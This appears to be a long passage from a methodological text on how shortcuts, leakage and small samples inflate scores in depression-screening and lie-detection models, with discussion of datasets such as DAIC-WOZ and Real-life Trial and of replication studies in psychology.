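In depression screening, the interviewer can also leave traces in the recordings. DAIC-WOZ, the best-known collection, comes from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. Its 189 participants, who include American veterans, talked to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer. A human operator in another room controlled her, using a stock of 191 prompts. The labels come from the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more counts as depressed.

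E-DAIC extends the collection to 275 people and adds interviews in which software runs Ellie without an operator. According to USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the training and development parts mix the two kinds of interview, while the test part contains only the automatic kind. (Researchers use development data to choose a model's settings.)

*The Androids Corpus* (Tao, Esposito and Vinciarelli, 2023) describes ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian speech. Psychiatrists diagnosed the depressed participants, and the researchers recorded them during treatment. The researchers recruited the controls, who had never had mental health problems, by word of mouth. A human interviewer, told to speak as little as possible, asked a few questions about everyday life.

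| Collection | Interviews | Interviewer | Source of label | Labelled depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 | Ellie, run by an operator | Questionnaire | 30% |
| E-DAIC | 275 | Ellie, run by an operator or software | Questionnaire | 24% |
| ANDROIDS | 116 | Human | Psychiatrist | 55% |

Tao and colleagues matched the two groups by age, gender and education, and conclude that differences in their speech depend mostly on the illness. But matching does not ensure that the interviewer treated both groups alike. Interviews averaged 199 seconds with depressed participants and 268 seconds with controls. Tao and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, but by their own averages and standard deviations, it is about five standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

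The participants' own turns account for 176 and 208 of those seconds. That leaves about 22 seconds per interview with depressed participants, and 60 with controls, for the interviewer's speech and the gaps between turns. The interviewer apparently spoke more to the controls, or waited longer for them.

The length of a recording can also depend on the participant's behaviour. When the same people read a fable aloud, the depressed participants took 53 seconds on average and the controls took 47. Everyone read the same text and nobody else was speaking, so this difference reflects how fast they read.

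### Models that see only the interviewer's words

In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models only on what participants said and others only on what Ellie said. They used a Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a graph network that links each interview to the words in it. On the 35 development interviews, the Longformer had a macro F1 of 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. The graph network scored 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's.

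The Longformer scored 0.60 using Ellie's words from the first half of each interview and 0.84 using those from the second half. The graph network estimates how strongly each word points to depression, which let Burdisso and colleagues locate the words it relied on. These were spread over the whole interview in the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they were concentrated after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems.

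Ellie can ask anyone whether they have been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she asks how long ago, and then questions such as "Do you still go to therapy now?" A model that reads only Ellie's side can therefore work out what the participant answered. Suppose she asks the therapy question in 60% of interviews with depressed people and 15% of the others. These rates are invented, but DAIC-WOZ does have 57 depressed participants and 132 others. Of the people who get the question, the share who are depressed would be

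$$\frac{0.60\times57}{0.60\times57+0.15\times132}\approx0.63$$

compared with 30% of all participants. A rule that flags everyone who gets the question would have a macro F1 of about 0.73 without using a word from the participant. It would miss depressed people who have never seen a doctor, though, and they are the people a screening tool most needs to find. It would also flag people who had therapy years ago and have recovered.

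*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on all three collections and added results on test data. The table gives the Longformer's macro F1 and the score expected from flipping a coin for each person.

| Data | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, five-fold average | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
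| DAIC-WOZ, development | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| E-DAIC, development | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| E-DAIC, test | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

On ANDROIDS, a participant's group can be identified almost perfectly from the interviewer's words, and with 116 people this cannot be luck. Watawana and colleagues found that the graph network relied on prompts about family, the past week and work. The interviewer was supposed to ask everyone the same questions, so the difference may lie in the wording or in how much the interviewer said. The gap between 22 and 60 seconds might be enough on its own to distinguish the groups.

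The test results for the other two collections are much less clear. The DAIC-WOZ test set has 47 people, 14 of them depressed, and a model that guessed by coin flip would score 0.6 or more on it about one time in 20. The interviewer-only Longformer's 0.53 is therefore no evidence that it learned anything useful for new people, and its 0.56 on E-DAIC is weak evidence at best. The participant-only Longformer did clearly better than chance on DAIC-WOZ, but its 0.40 on E-DAIC is about what a model would get by labelling everyone "not depressed".

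With the participants' words, the graph network scored 0.85 on DAIC-WOZ's development data but only 0.59 on its test data. With Ellie's words, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.62. One likely reason is that Watawana and colleagues tried several versions of each model and kept the one with the best development score. With 35 people in the development data, the best of several scores depends a good deal on luck. Even on those same 35 people, the interviewer-only Longformer scored 0.84 in the 2024 study and 0.73 in the 2026 one. Ellie's follow-up questions do leave a pattern in DAIC-WOZ, but these experiments don't show how much it helps a model on new participants.

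An "interviewer-only" model could also be partly detecting how long the participant stayed silent, because of errors in automatic transcripts. ANDROIDS has no published transcripts and E-DAIC has them only for participants, so Watawana and colleagues transcribed both speakers with a version of Whisper. Whisper invents phrases more often in recordings with long silences. One E-DAIC transcript has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!", which is probably such a phrase.

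In *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, which introduced a competition using E-DAIC, Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019) worried that an operator might steer an interview towards signs of depression. Even if software replaces the operator, the questions can still reveal a participant's answers, for example when the software asks a follow-up question only after a "yes".

Removing the interviewer's turns does not always remove every trace of the interviewer, because people repeat words from the question. One E-DAIC participant, asked whether therapy was useful, replied "therapy is useful". The participant's microphone may also pick up the interviewer's voice. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database* documentation notes that small amounts of it may be audible in the recordings, and advises researchers to use the transcripts to deal with this.

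### The case for including the interviewer

A "yes" means one thing after "Do you sleep well?" and another after "Do you often feel hopeless?" Burdisso and colleagues cite four papers that include the interviewer's turns to give this context. Clinicians also consider a patient's history, so a model that uses information about past therapy is relying on real evidence about depression.

Research on dementia gives this argument some support. In *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025), a model trained on both speakers' audio reached an AUROC of 0.81, about 4% higher than with the participant's audio alone and 5% higher than with the interviewer's alone. The questions may help the model interpret the answers, or examiners may speak differently to people who are struggling. The second explanation would account for the interviewer's audio being nearly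 as informative as the participant's. A smaller version of the model did about as well with the interviewer's audio alone as with both speakers'.

The best way to decide between these explanations is to ask everyone the same questions in the same order. The interviewer's words then contain no information about the label, so if including them improves the score, they must be helping the model interpret the answers. With existing interviews, researchers could keep only the questions that everyone heard, along with the answers, and train models with and without the text of the questions. They could also shuffle the questions within each interview. If shuffling doesn't change the score, the model is probably using which questions the interviewer asked rather than how they relate to the answers.

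Using the interviewer's questions as context would be justified if a model given them still beat a participant-only model in these tests, and did so again with a different interviewer. Neither Burdisso and colleagues nor Watawana and colleagues ran such a comparison. The 2024 paper combined the two graph networks, flagging people only when both models flagged them, and macro F1 rose to 0.90. Combining the Longformers in the same way gave 0.79, below the 0.84 for Ellie's words alone. But each of the combined models was given only one speaker's words, so none could use a question to interpret an answer.

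Follow-up questions are also legitimate evidence if the finished product will ask them by the same rules. For the drivers' conversational app, the team could then keep them in the model's input. But the team should compare the model with a single direct question, such as "Have you ever been treated for depression?" If the answer predicts the diagnosis as well as the model does, the team doesn't need the recordings.

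### Gender in DAIC-WOZ

Recruitment can also create a shortcut. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020) reports that 17 of the 44 women in the DAIC-WOZ training data were depressed (39%), compared with 14 of the 63 men (22%). A model can therefore improve its guesses by recognising a woman's voice. Depression is more common among women, but recognising that a speaker is a woman does not show whether she is depressed.

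Bailey and Plumbley retrained an existing audio model on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed men and women. Its average F1 on the 35 development interviews fell from 0.627 to 0.539. The smaller training set is unlikely to explain this, because the original method already balanced depressed and non-depressed people, so the number of interviews only fell from 62 to 56. The scores of models trained on the raw sound wave changed much less, by between −5% and +3%. Bailey and Plumbley suggest that the first model's input, a spectrogram, emphasises pitch and so makes gender easier to detect. With 35 people, though, a difference of this size depends on how the model classifies a few of them.

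In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the DAIC-WOZ test set, where 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men are depressed. Although these rates are similar, their uncorrected model, which received each person's gender as an input, predicted depression 2.6 times as often for women as for men. They then trained a second network to predict depression from gender alone and subtracted its influence from the result. This lowered the ratio to 0.72, meaning the corrected model predicted depression more often for men. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.2%, which is one more correct answer among 47 people and too small a gain to show that the corrected model detects depression better.

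### Tests with the person's behaviour removed

Before trusting a good score, a team can train the same kind of model on parts of the recordings that should not reveal the label. Each test in the table checks for a different trace of the recording procedure.

| Train only on | Trace it can expose | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Silences, joined together and cut to equal length | Room, microphone, volume | The sound of breathing may remain |
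| Video with the person masked out | Room, lighting, camera position | The outline of the mask may show posture |
| The interviewer's words | Follow-up questions, unequal treatment | Interviewers react to real behaviour |
| Length, date, device and session number | Groups recorded separately | Length may reflect how much someone talks |
| Age and gender | Uneven recruitment | Both may be real risk factors |

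The silences need to be of equal length because pauses are often part of the behaviour, and a model that uses their length may be picking up something about the person rather than the hum of the room. In the dementia paper with both speakers' audio, adding silence to the speech raised AUROC by 10–15% when the model separated two groups, probably because people with dementia hesitate while they search for words.

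In E-DAIC, a human operator controlled Ellie in sessions numbered 300 to 492 and software controlled her in those numbered 600 to 718, so a model could use the session number to tell which was in control. In DAIC-WOZ, the format of Ellie's transcripts changes after participant 363, because software produced the later ones and put a code before each of her lines. A model that reads the raw files could therefore tell early participants from late ones. This would matter only if the share of depressed people differed between the two periods, which is quick to check.

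Every score from these tests needs a comparison with chance. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained models on silences, first seconds and full recordings from five clinical speech collections. On the original E-DAIC audio, silences gave a weighted F1 (F1 for each class, weighted by the size of the class) between 0.66 and 0.74, and full recordings gave 0.66 to 0.75. Jouaiti and Ma take such results as a sign that models may be using traces of the recording conditions. But 209 of the 275 people are not depressed, so a model that always answers "not depressed" would score about

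$$\frac{209}{275}\times\frac{2\times209}{2\times209+66}\approx0.66$$

Neither the silences nor the speech improved on that by much, if at all. The more obvious conclusion is that these models learned very little about depression from any of the E-DAIC audio.

Jouaiti and Ma's result on UCLASS is better evidence that silence can identify where a recording was made. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so they had the model predict the recording location, such as a clinic or a university. The model reached a weighted F1 of 0.89 from silences alone, though they do not report how many recordings came from each location.

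If a model does well on recordings with the person's behaviour removed, the next step is to remove the suspected cue and repeat both tests, as Liu and colleagues did with noise and volume. The score without the behaviour should fall to chance, and the score on the full recordings then gives a fairer estimate. Removing one cue may leave others. Jouaiti and Ma found that their model relied mostly on loudness in TORGO, a collection of speech from seven people with a motor speech disorder and eight without. After they equalised the volume, the model still scored 0.92 on silences. Each test covered only about three of the 15 speakers, so that score is very uncertain.

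In small datasets, beating a coin flip is too easy a test, because researchers usually try many settings and report the best result. A fairer test is to shuffle the labels among the people, rerun the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, and repeat this a few hundred times. If 5% of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, luck alone would produce such a score about one time in 20.

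Preventing traces of the recording procedure is easier than removing them. The drivers' team can record everyone on their own phones with the same five questions, before anyone knows the diagnosis. But its recruitment plan requires at least 30 of the 50 women with depression to come from other delivery firms, while allowing all 50 women without depression to come from the original firm. If the team recruits for its training data in the same way, any sign that a woman works elsewhere, such as the name of a depot or the sound of a different company phone, will predict depression and give the model a shortcut. The team should therefore recruit 30 of the women without depression from those other firms too.

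## Testing on new people and new datasets

After removing the shortcuts it can find, the drivers' team still has to learn how well the model works on drivers the team has never recorded. What a test can show depends on how the test recordings differ from the training recordings. A high score on new clips of the same drivers is weak evidence that the model works on other drivers, and even testing on other drivers at the firm gives only weak evidence about people outside it.

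### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test on | Example | What a good score supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | Some of Tomasz's clips are in training, others in testing | The model can label more clips of people it has already met | It may recognise their voices |
| New people | All of Tomasz's clips are in testing | It works on more people from the same recruitment and recording | The room, phone or questions may predict the label |
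| New sites or dates | Drivers at another depot, or next winter | The result does not depend on one place or season | The team's questions and labelling habits are the same |
| New datasets | Another group's recordings and labels | The model has learned something common to both datasets | Both may contain the same shortcut, and neither may resemble the app |
| A prospective trial | Drivers who start using the app after the team has fixed the model | The model works in this firm at this time | Another firm, or the same firm in three years, may differ |

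A model can score much higher on randomly held-out clips than on new people. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017) used images of the iris to predict gender. With different people in training and testing, accuracy averaged 61% over ten random splits. On an earlier version of the dataset, with the same people in both sets, a single split could give 100%, apparently because the classifier had learned to recognise individual irises.

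Splitting by person takes more care with conversations. If Ana talks to Ben and Ben talks to Carla, both conversations have to go on the same side of the split, or Ben will be in both the training and test data. The turn-taking tests on Seamless Interaction had this problem with pairs. An interviewer who can be heard also counts as a person in the split.

Scores usually fall as the test gets stronger, as they did for phone-based models of mood on new students and for most models of faces and speech on other datasets. They don't always fall, because a new dataset can be easier than the old one. A cross-dataset test uses a dataset collected separately from the training data. If the score drops, the test alone does not show why, as with the face datasets. A good score also does not prove that the model has learned the right thing. If depression is more common among the women in both datasets,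 a model that recognises women's voices will beat chance on both.

In a prospective trial, the drivers' team would fix the model and its threshold, let drivers use the app, and compare its answers with a clinician's diagnosis. The clinician must not see the app's answer first, or it may influence the diagnosis. The trial could also reveal problems that recordings can't show, such as drivers closing the app after the first question or ignoring its advice to see a doctor.

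### Three main kinds of leakage

Leakage can make a test weaker than it looks. Leakage is information that is available in training or testing but will be missing in use, and it inflates measured performance. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide it into three main kinds and eight types.

One main kind is a failure to keep training and test data apart. Suppose a team has 50 people and 1,000 features of their speech, and keeps the feature most strongly correlated with depression. Even if all 1,000 are unrelated to depression, the best one will typically correlate with it at about 0.46. If the team picks the feature using all 50 people and only then splits them into training and test sets, the correlation will show up in the test set too. Duplicates cause the same problem. Teams that enlarge a video dataset by adding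 a mirror image of every clip have to keep each clip and its mirror image on the same side of the split.

Leakage also occurs when a model uses a feature it should not have. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of predicting high blood pressure from data that include the patient's blood-pressure drugs. In interviews about depression, Ellie's follow-up questions about therapy would be such a feature if the finished tool will not ask them. Deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowing how the tool will be used, so software cannot check it automatically.

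The remaining kind is a test set that does not come from the population or setting the claim is about. It includes tests on people who also appear in training, and tests of forecasts on data older than the training data. It also includes sampling bias. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A team with depression interviews might likewise drop everyone whose questionnaire score is close to the cut-off. If the model is right about 90% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones, and 30% of people are borderline, its accuracy on everyone is

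$$0.7\times0.90+0.3\times0.60=0.81$$

and the team would report 90%.

Earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. Under the wider definition, which does, the same test can be sound or leaky depending on what the paper claims. For example, Ana's team excluded people who take sedatives. That is harmless if the paper limits its claim to people who don't take them, but it is leakage if the claim covers all patients. This seems right, since the error is in how the paper gets from the score to the claim.

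Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update, in May 2024. It includes eight papers on recognising emotion, which processed data or selected features using the training and test sets together, and three on diagnosing autism. The list collects reviews that found errors, and one review of 171 law papers supplies 156 of the 648, so the count cannot be read as a rate. It probably also misses many cases, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

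### The courtroom clips

Lie detection from video has had nearly all of these problems. People can tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, according to research cited in *SVC 2025* (2025), which introduced a competition for lie-detection models. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) lists published results for models on one dataset of courtroom videos, with accuracies from video alone ranging from 57% to 100%.

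That dataset, Real-life Trial, has 121 clips averaging 28 seconds, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. *SVC 2026*, the paper on the second competition (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), reports 56 speakers, 21 of them women. Other papers give 58 or 59, which complicates splitting the clips by person.

The labels come from verdicts and police investigations. Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, several of whom built the dataset, explain the rules in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*. When a trial ended in a guilty verdict, deceptive clips came from the defendant and truthful ones from witnesses. Sometimes both came from the same suspect, who denied the crime in one clip and described facts that the police had confirmed in another. Testimony in favour of a guilty suspect counted as deceptive, and statements by people whom a court later exonerated counted as truthful.

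A guilty verdict does not prove that a particular half-minute of testimony was a lie, and Şen and colleagues accept that nobody can be certain about every clip. The labelling rules also tie the label to the speaker's role. In the researchers' analysis, "not" was the word most typical of deceptive speakers, who tended to deny accusations, while truthful speakers tended to recount events. A model could therefore score well by distinguishing defendants from witnesses. Innocent defendants also deny accusations, so such a model could label them deceptive, which is the error a court would most want to avoid.

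### Recognising the speaker instead of the lie

Many speakers appear in several clips, and one appears in 21 of the 110 clips that Camara and colleagues used. *Deception Detection in Videos* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2017) points out that the same person is often either deceptive or truthful in all of their clips. A model trained on a clip of a speaker labelled "deceptive" can then classify that speaker's other clips correctly by recognising the face, the voice or the courtroom in the background.

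Suppose 60% of the test clips show someone who is also in the training data, and that everyone either always lies or always tells the truth. A model that recognises faces perfectly and knows nothing about lying would be right about all of those clips and half of the rest:

$$0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.80$$

Şen and colleagues say that two earlier papers, which reported accuracies of 84.16% and 97%, appear to have included other clips of the tested person in the training data. They tested one person at a time after training on everyone else, and made one prediction per person instead of one per clip. Accuracy was 83.05% with facial movements marked by hand and 72.88% with a fully automatic system. Wu and colleagues also tested on people who were not in the training data, and their automatic system had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.877, where chance is about 0.52 for their 104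 clips.

These scores are lower than 97% but still well above chance. Neither paper reports the same model under both kinds of split, as the iris paper did, so they don't show how many percentage points a model gains by recognising people. The automatic 72.88% is only 43 correct answers out of 59, and answering "truthful" every time would give 35. It is also the best result from 15 combinations of features and classifiers that Şen and colleagues tried on the same 59 people.

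The paper also reports that its system beat the average of three human judges, who scored 71.79% with full video. But all the human percentages in the comparison are multiples of one thirteenth, which 59 people could not produce. The human scores seem to rest on far fewer people, perhaps only 13, so a one-point lead over them doesn't show that the system is better.

Splitting a dataset by person does not remove shortcuts that many people share. Mambreyan counts 76 clips of women, 64.5% of them labelled as lies, and 45 clips of men, 26.7% of them labelled as lies, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*. Labelling every clip of a woman as a lie and every clip of a man as truthful would be correct for 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%.

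Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, trained a classifier only to tell women from men and used its answers to predict lies. It reached 64.6% accuracy. A classifier trained on the real lie labels reached only 57.4%, although it ranked clips better (an AUC of 69.3% against 59.3%). On a dataset without this link between sex and lying, the lie-detection techniques they tested did no better than chance.

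Much of the imbalance comes from a few women with many clips. When Şen and colleagues count people instead of clips and label them by verdict alone, 11 of 23 women and 13 of 36 men are labelled deceptive. Guessing by sex would then be no more accurate than always answering "truthful". Giving one answer per person, as they did, therefore partly remedies this shortcut too.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar datasets

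Four other collections often appear in cross-dataset tests. In Bag-of-Lies, 35 people in a laboratory described pictures and chose when to lie. In MU3D, 80 people each recorded two truths and two lies about people they knew. Box of Lies comes from a game on an American talk show. DOLOS has 1,675 clips of 213 people from a British comedy game show. MU3D has the best design for ruling out shortcuts, because everyone lies in half of their clips, so recognising the speaker or the speaker's sex does not help a model detect lies.

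For the 2026 competition, teams could train on the courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies, Box of Lies and MU3D. Eighteen teams submitted results, and the top three reached accuracies of 71.35%, 57.62% and 57.22% in the final phase. The second and third teams had F1 scores of only 7.69% and 11.31%. The second team's accuracy and F1 together imply that its system correctly detected the scored class in less than 2% of all clips, so it probably gave nearly every clip the same answer. The winning system, which turned facial measurements into written descriptions for a language model to analyse, produced the most encouraging result so far. But Zhu and colleagues describe only the first-phase test set, 382 clips from DOLOS, and not the clips used for the final scores.

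In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes a short report on the video and audio before answering. They compared a baseline with a full version that adds two components. One makes the features more stable by balancing patterns shared across people against patterns specific to a clip, and the other discourages the model from relying on the voice or the video alone. The table gives accuracy, alongside the score for always choosing the more common answer.

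| Test dataset | Always the same answer | Baseline, trained on the other two | Full model, trained on the other two | Full model, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 53.7% | 54.1% | 63.5% | 73.2% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50.2% | 50.5% | 59.6% | 63.5% |
| MU3D | 50.0% | 51.2% | 57.2% | 61.3% |
| Average | 51.3% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 66.0% |

The baseline learned almost nothing that transferred. The full model did better on all three datasets, and scored about six points lower on average when it was trained on other datasets. Huang and colleagues report 87.8% on the courtroom clips. The difference between this and 60.1% doesn't measure the effect of moving to a new dataset, because the two figures come from different test sets. Huang and colleagues also don't state how they split the clips, so the same speakers may have been in both training and testing.

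Even with a clean split, 87.8% would be imprecise. Treating the 56 speakers as the independent units, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.878\times0.122}{56}}\approx0.086$$

or 8.6 points either way. This still flatters the result if accuracy is an average over clips, because a few speakers supply so many of them. If the model is right or wrong about all of a person's clips together, the effective number of people is

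$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(s/m)^2}$$

where $m$ is the mean number of clips per person and $s$ the standard deviation. Camara and colleagues give $n=51$, $m=2.2$ and $s=3.5$ for their version of the dataset, which makes the effective number about 14 and the margin about 17 points. The previous best model in Huang and colleagues' comparison scored 86.7%, a difference of about one clip.

High courtroom scores could be legitimate, because serious lies may be easier to detect than lies in a game. Some psychologists hold that people with a lot to lose feel more fear and guilt, which show in the face and voice. Camara and colleagues found that a network trained on Box of Lies was more accurate on the courtroom clips than on Box of Lies itself. A shortcut based on the speaker's sex can't easily explain this, because men lie more often than women in the study's version of Box of Lies. But this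 was one small experiment, and adding the game-show clips to courtroom training data lowered accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also released T4-Deception, a dataset of 1,695 clips from four countries' versions of a television show in which one contestant tells the truth about their identity and two pretend to be that person. Their model averaged 62.6% when trained and tested on clips from the same country. Two-thirds of the clips are deceptive, so if the test data had the same proportion, answering "deceptive" every time would have scored 66.7%.

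### Tuning on the target dataset

A cross-dataset score estimates performance on unfamiliar data only if the target dataset had no influence on the model. Training on that dataset breaks this condition, and so, less obviously, does using scores on it to choose between models. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on 320 clips, half of them lies, and all 20 perform at chance. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will score about 55% on average, which the team could report as a small success in generalization.

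Within one dataset, Şen and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.05% to 84.18% by using the test results to choose the weights for combining face and voice. They explain this and treat the lower figure as their main result, but their conclusion quotes the higher one.

A team can avoid the problem by choosing its settings using only the training datasets. With three datasets, it trains on two, tests on the third, repeats this for each in turn and picks the settings with the best average score. It then runs the chosen model on the target dataset once. If the team changes the model in response to the result, the target has become part of development and the team needs another dataset for the final test. Competitions help by keeping the test labels secret, though a team that can submit many times can still tune its model to the scores it receives.

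Other researchers' published scores also influence how teams design their methods. If a field reports results on the same three or four lie datasets for years, it will gradually favour methods that happen to suit those datasets, even if every team follows the rules. Only new recordings fully solve this problem, and they are hard to get for lie detection. In a prospective trial of the drivers' app, a clinician can diagnose each driver within a week, but testing a courtroom lie detector would require somebody to establish independently which witnesses had lied, which is difficult even for courts.

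## Reproducing and replicating the results

Suppose Ana's team publishes its result of 85% accuracy and a second team doubts it. The second team can try to reproduce the result with the original data or replicate it with new people. Psychologists have made hundreds of such attempts since 2011, and about half of their replications have failed. Machine-learning researchers seldom collect new data to test an old claim, so we can learn more from psychology about what these checks can reveal.

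### The replication crisis, 2011 to 2015

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. According to *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, his paper made many researchers worry about how much freedom they had in designing and analysing studies. Independent teams then failed to replicate his results. *Crisis Ahead?*, on whether human-robot interaction studies have the same problems, describes another 2011 article showing that flexible analysis could produce a significant result for any hypothesis. Around the same time, the social psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to fabricating data.

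Flexible analysis does far more damage than its innocent appearance suggests. If an effect doesn't exist, one test at the usual 5% level will still find it 5% of the time. A researcher might try five analyses, with different rules for excluding participants or different outcomes, and report the one that worked. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^5\approx0.23$$

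In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies. Between 36% and 68% succeeded, depending on how success is defined, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*.

### The SCORE project

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, April 2026) reports a larger test. SCORE, a project funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education, business, political science and sociology. The replications found a significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when every paper has equal weight regardless of how many claims it supplied. In nearly 10% of papers, weighted the same way, the replication found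 a significant result in the opposite direction.

The replications were large enough that their median chance of detecting an effect of the original size was 99.6%. But the effects were generally smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, down from 0.25. A typical effect therefore accounted for 1% of the variation between people, instead of about 6%. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they chose only positive results to replicate, some of which overestimate the effect by chance.

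They also applied 13 measures of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. An imaginary pair of studies with the typical values from SCORE shows how the measures can give such different results. The original study found a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people, and the replication found one of 0.10 in 545. The table applies five of the measures to this pair.

| Measure of success | Imaginary pair | Papers that succeeded in SCORE |
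|---|---|---|
| The two studies, pooled, show a significant effect | Success (pooled correlation 0.14) | 75% |
| The replication falls within the range predicted from the original, allowing for error in both | Success (range 0.09 to 0.39) | 51% |
| The replication is significant in the original direction | Success | 49% |
| The replication falls within the original's confidence interval | Failure (interval 0.12 to 0.37) | 39% |
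| The original falls within the replication's confidence interval | Failure (interval 0.02 to 0.18) | 29% |

Pooling gives the highest rate partly because it includes the original study, which was positive. The measures in the last two rows require a similar effect size, so even a replication that finds a much *larger* effect can fail. Tyner and colleagues do not pick a best measure, and think the verdict on any single study matters less than the evidence that builds up over time.

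*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) used simulations based on SCORE's data to test measures of replication success. At typical sample sizes, the measures could not reliably determine whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. The paper then pooled each pair of studies using methods that correct for bias in the original. The pooled estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, but the methods still rejected the null hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs.

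Many of the effects are therefore probably real but much smaller than the original papers reported. Effects this small may be good enough for a theory but usually not for a screening tool, because a cue with a correlation of 0.10 gives very little information about one person.

### Repeating an analysis on the same data

Reproduction should be easier than replication, since nothing about the participants can change, but it often fails at the first step, getting the data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE's other studies. In one of them, researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They tested 143 papers and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. The approximate rate was 91% when the original team had shared both data and code, and 38% when researchers had to rebuild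 the dataset from public sources. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even when researchers had both data and code, simply running the code was enough for only about 63% of papers.

In another SCORE study, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using methods they chose themselves. Only 34% of their results were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The analysts reached the same conclusion as the original in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or were inconclusive in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%. *Same Data, Divergent Results*, from the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), adds that the mean effect fell from 0.73 to 0.49 and that analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match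 the original. Results from experiments held up better than those from observational studies, which is a concern for recordings of behaviour because most are observational.

These papers are at least eight years old, and journals have since tightened their rules. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a newer test, in which 67 teams from the Institute for Replication checked 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

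Missing files probably explain most of that gap. Complete raw data were available for 46.3% of articles (31 of the 67 reports), and in 19 reports the teams fully reproduced the article from raw data. If those 19 were all among the 31, the success rate with complete raw data was about 61%, close to the rate with the final datasets. The teams also found coding or reporting errors in about 63% of articles, but only about a quarter of all articles had an error serious enough that it might affect the results.

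In Ana's study, the raw data are the videos and questionnaires, and the final dataset might be a table with one row of facial and vocal measurements per clip. A second team with only the table could check the 85%, but not which recordings the first team threw out for poor light. If those came mostly from people who were too depressed to open the curtains, the second team couldn't tell from the table.

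### Causes in psychology and machine learning

Hullman and colleagues compare the reasons for failure in the two fields. In psychology they emphasise small samples, noisy measurements and flexible analysis, all made worse by journals' preference for significant results. With 100 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, any study of that size that finds a significant correlation in the right direction will report at least twice the true value, and the effect will seem to shrink when somebody repeats the study.

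Machine-learning papers seldom depend on a significance test, but a new model usually has to beat the best published score, which filters results in a similar way. Suppose the best score on a test set of 50 people is 70%, and ten teams each build a model whose true accuracy is 65%. Each model has about a 19% chance of classifying at least 36 people correctly, so on average about two of the ten will score at least 72% and appear to be an improvement. Reusing the same benchmark for years creates more chances for a high score by luck, and leakage raises scores further. Hullman and colleagues also cite cases in which careful tuning of older methods removed the apparent advantage of newer ones.

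Both fields often leave the target population unstated. Hullman and colleagues argue that in machine learning this can make a claim impossible to refute. If a paper claims only that its model scored 85% on a certain dataset, poor results on other people don't contradict it, and nobody can draw a second sample from a population the paper never described. The claim "The model will be right about at least 80% of adults who answer a poster in a general hospital" is riskier and more useful, because a second team could recruit people the same way and show that it is wrong.

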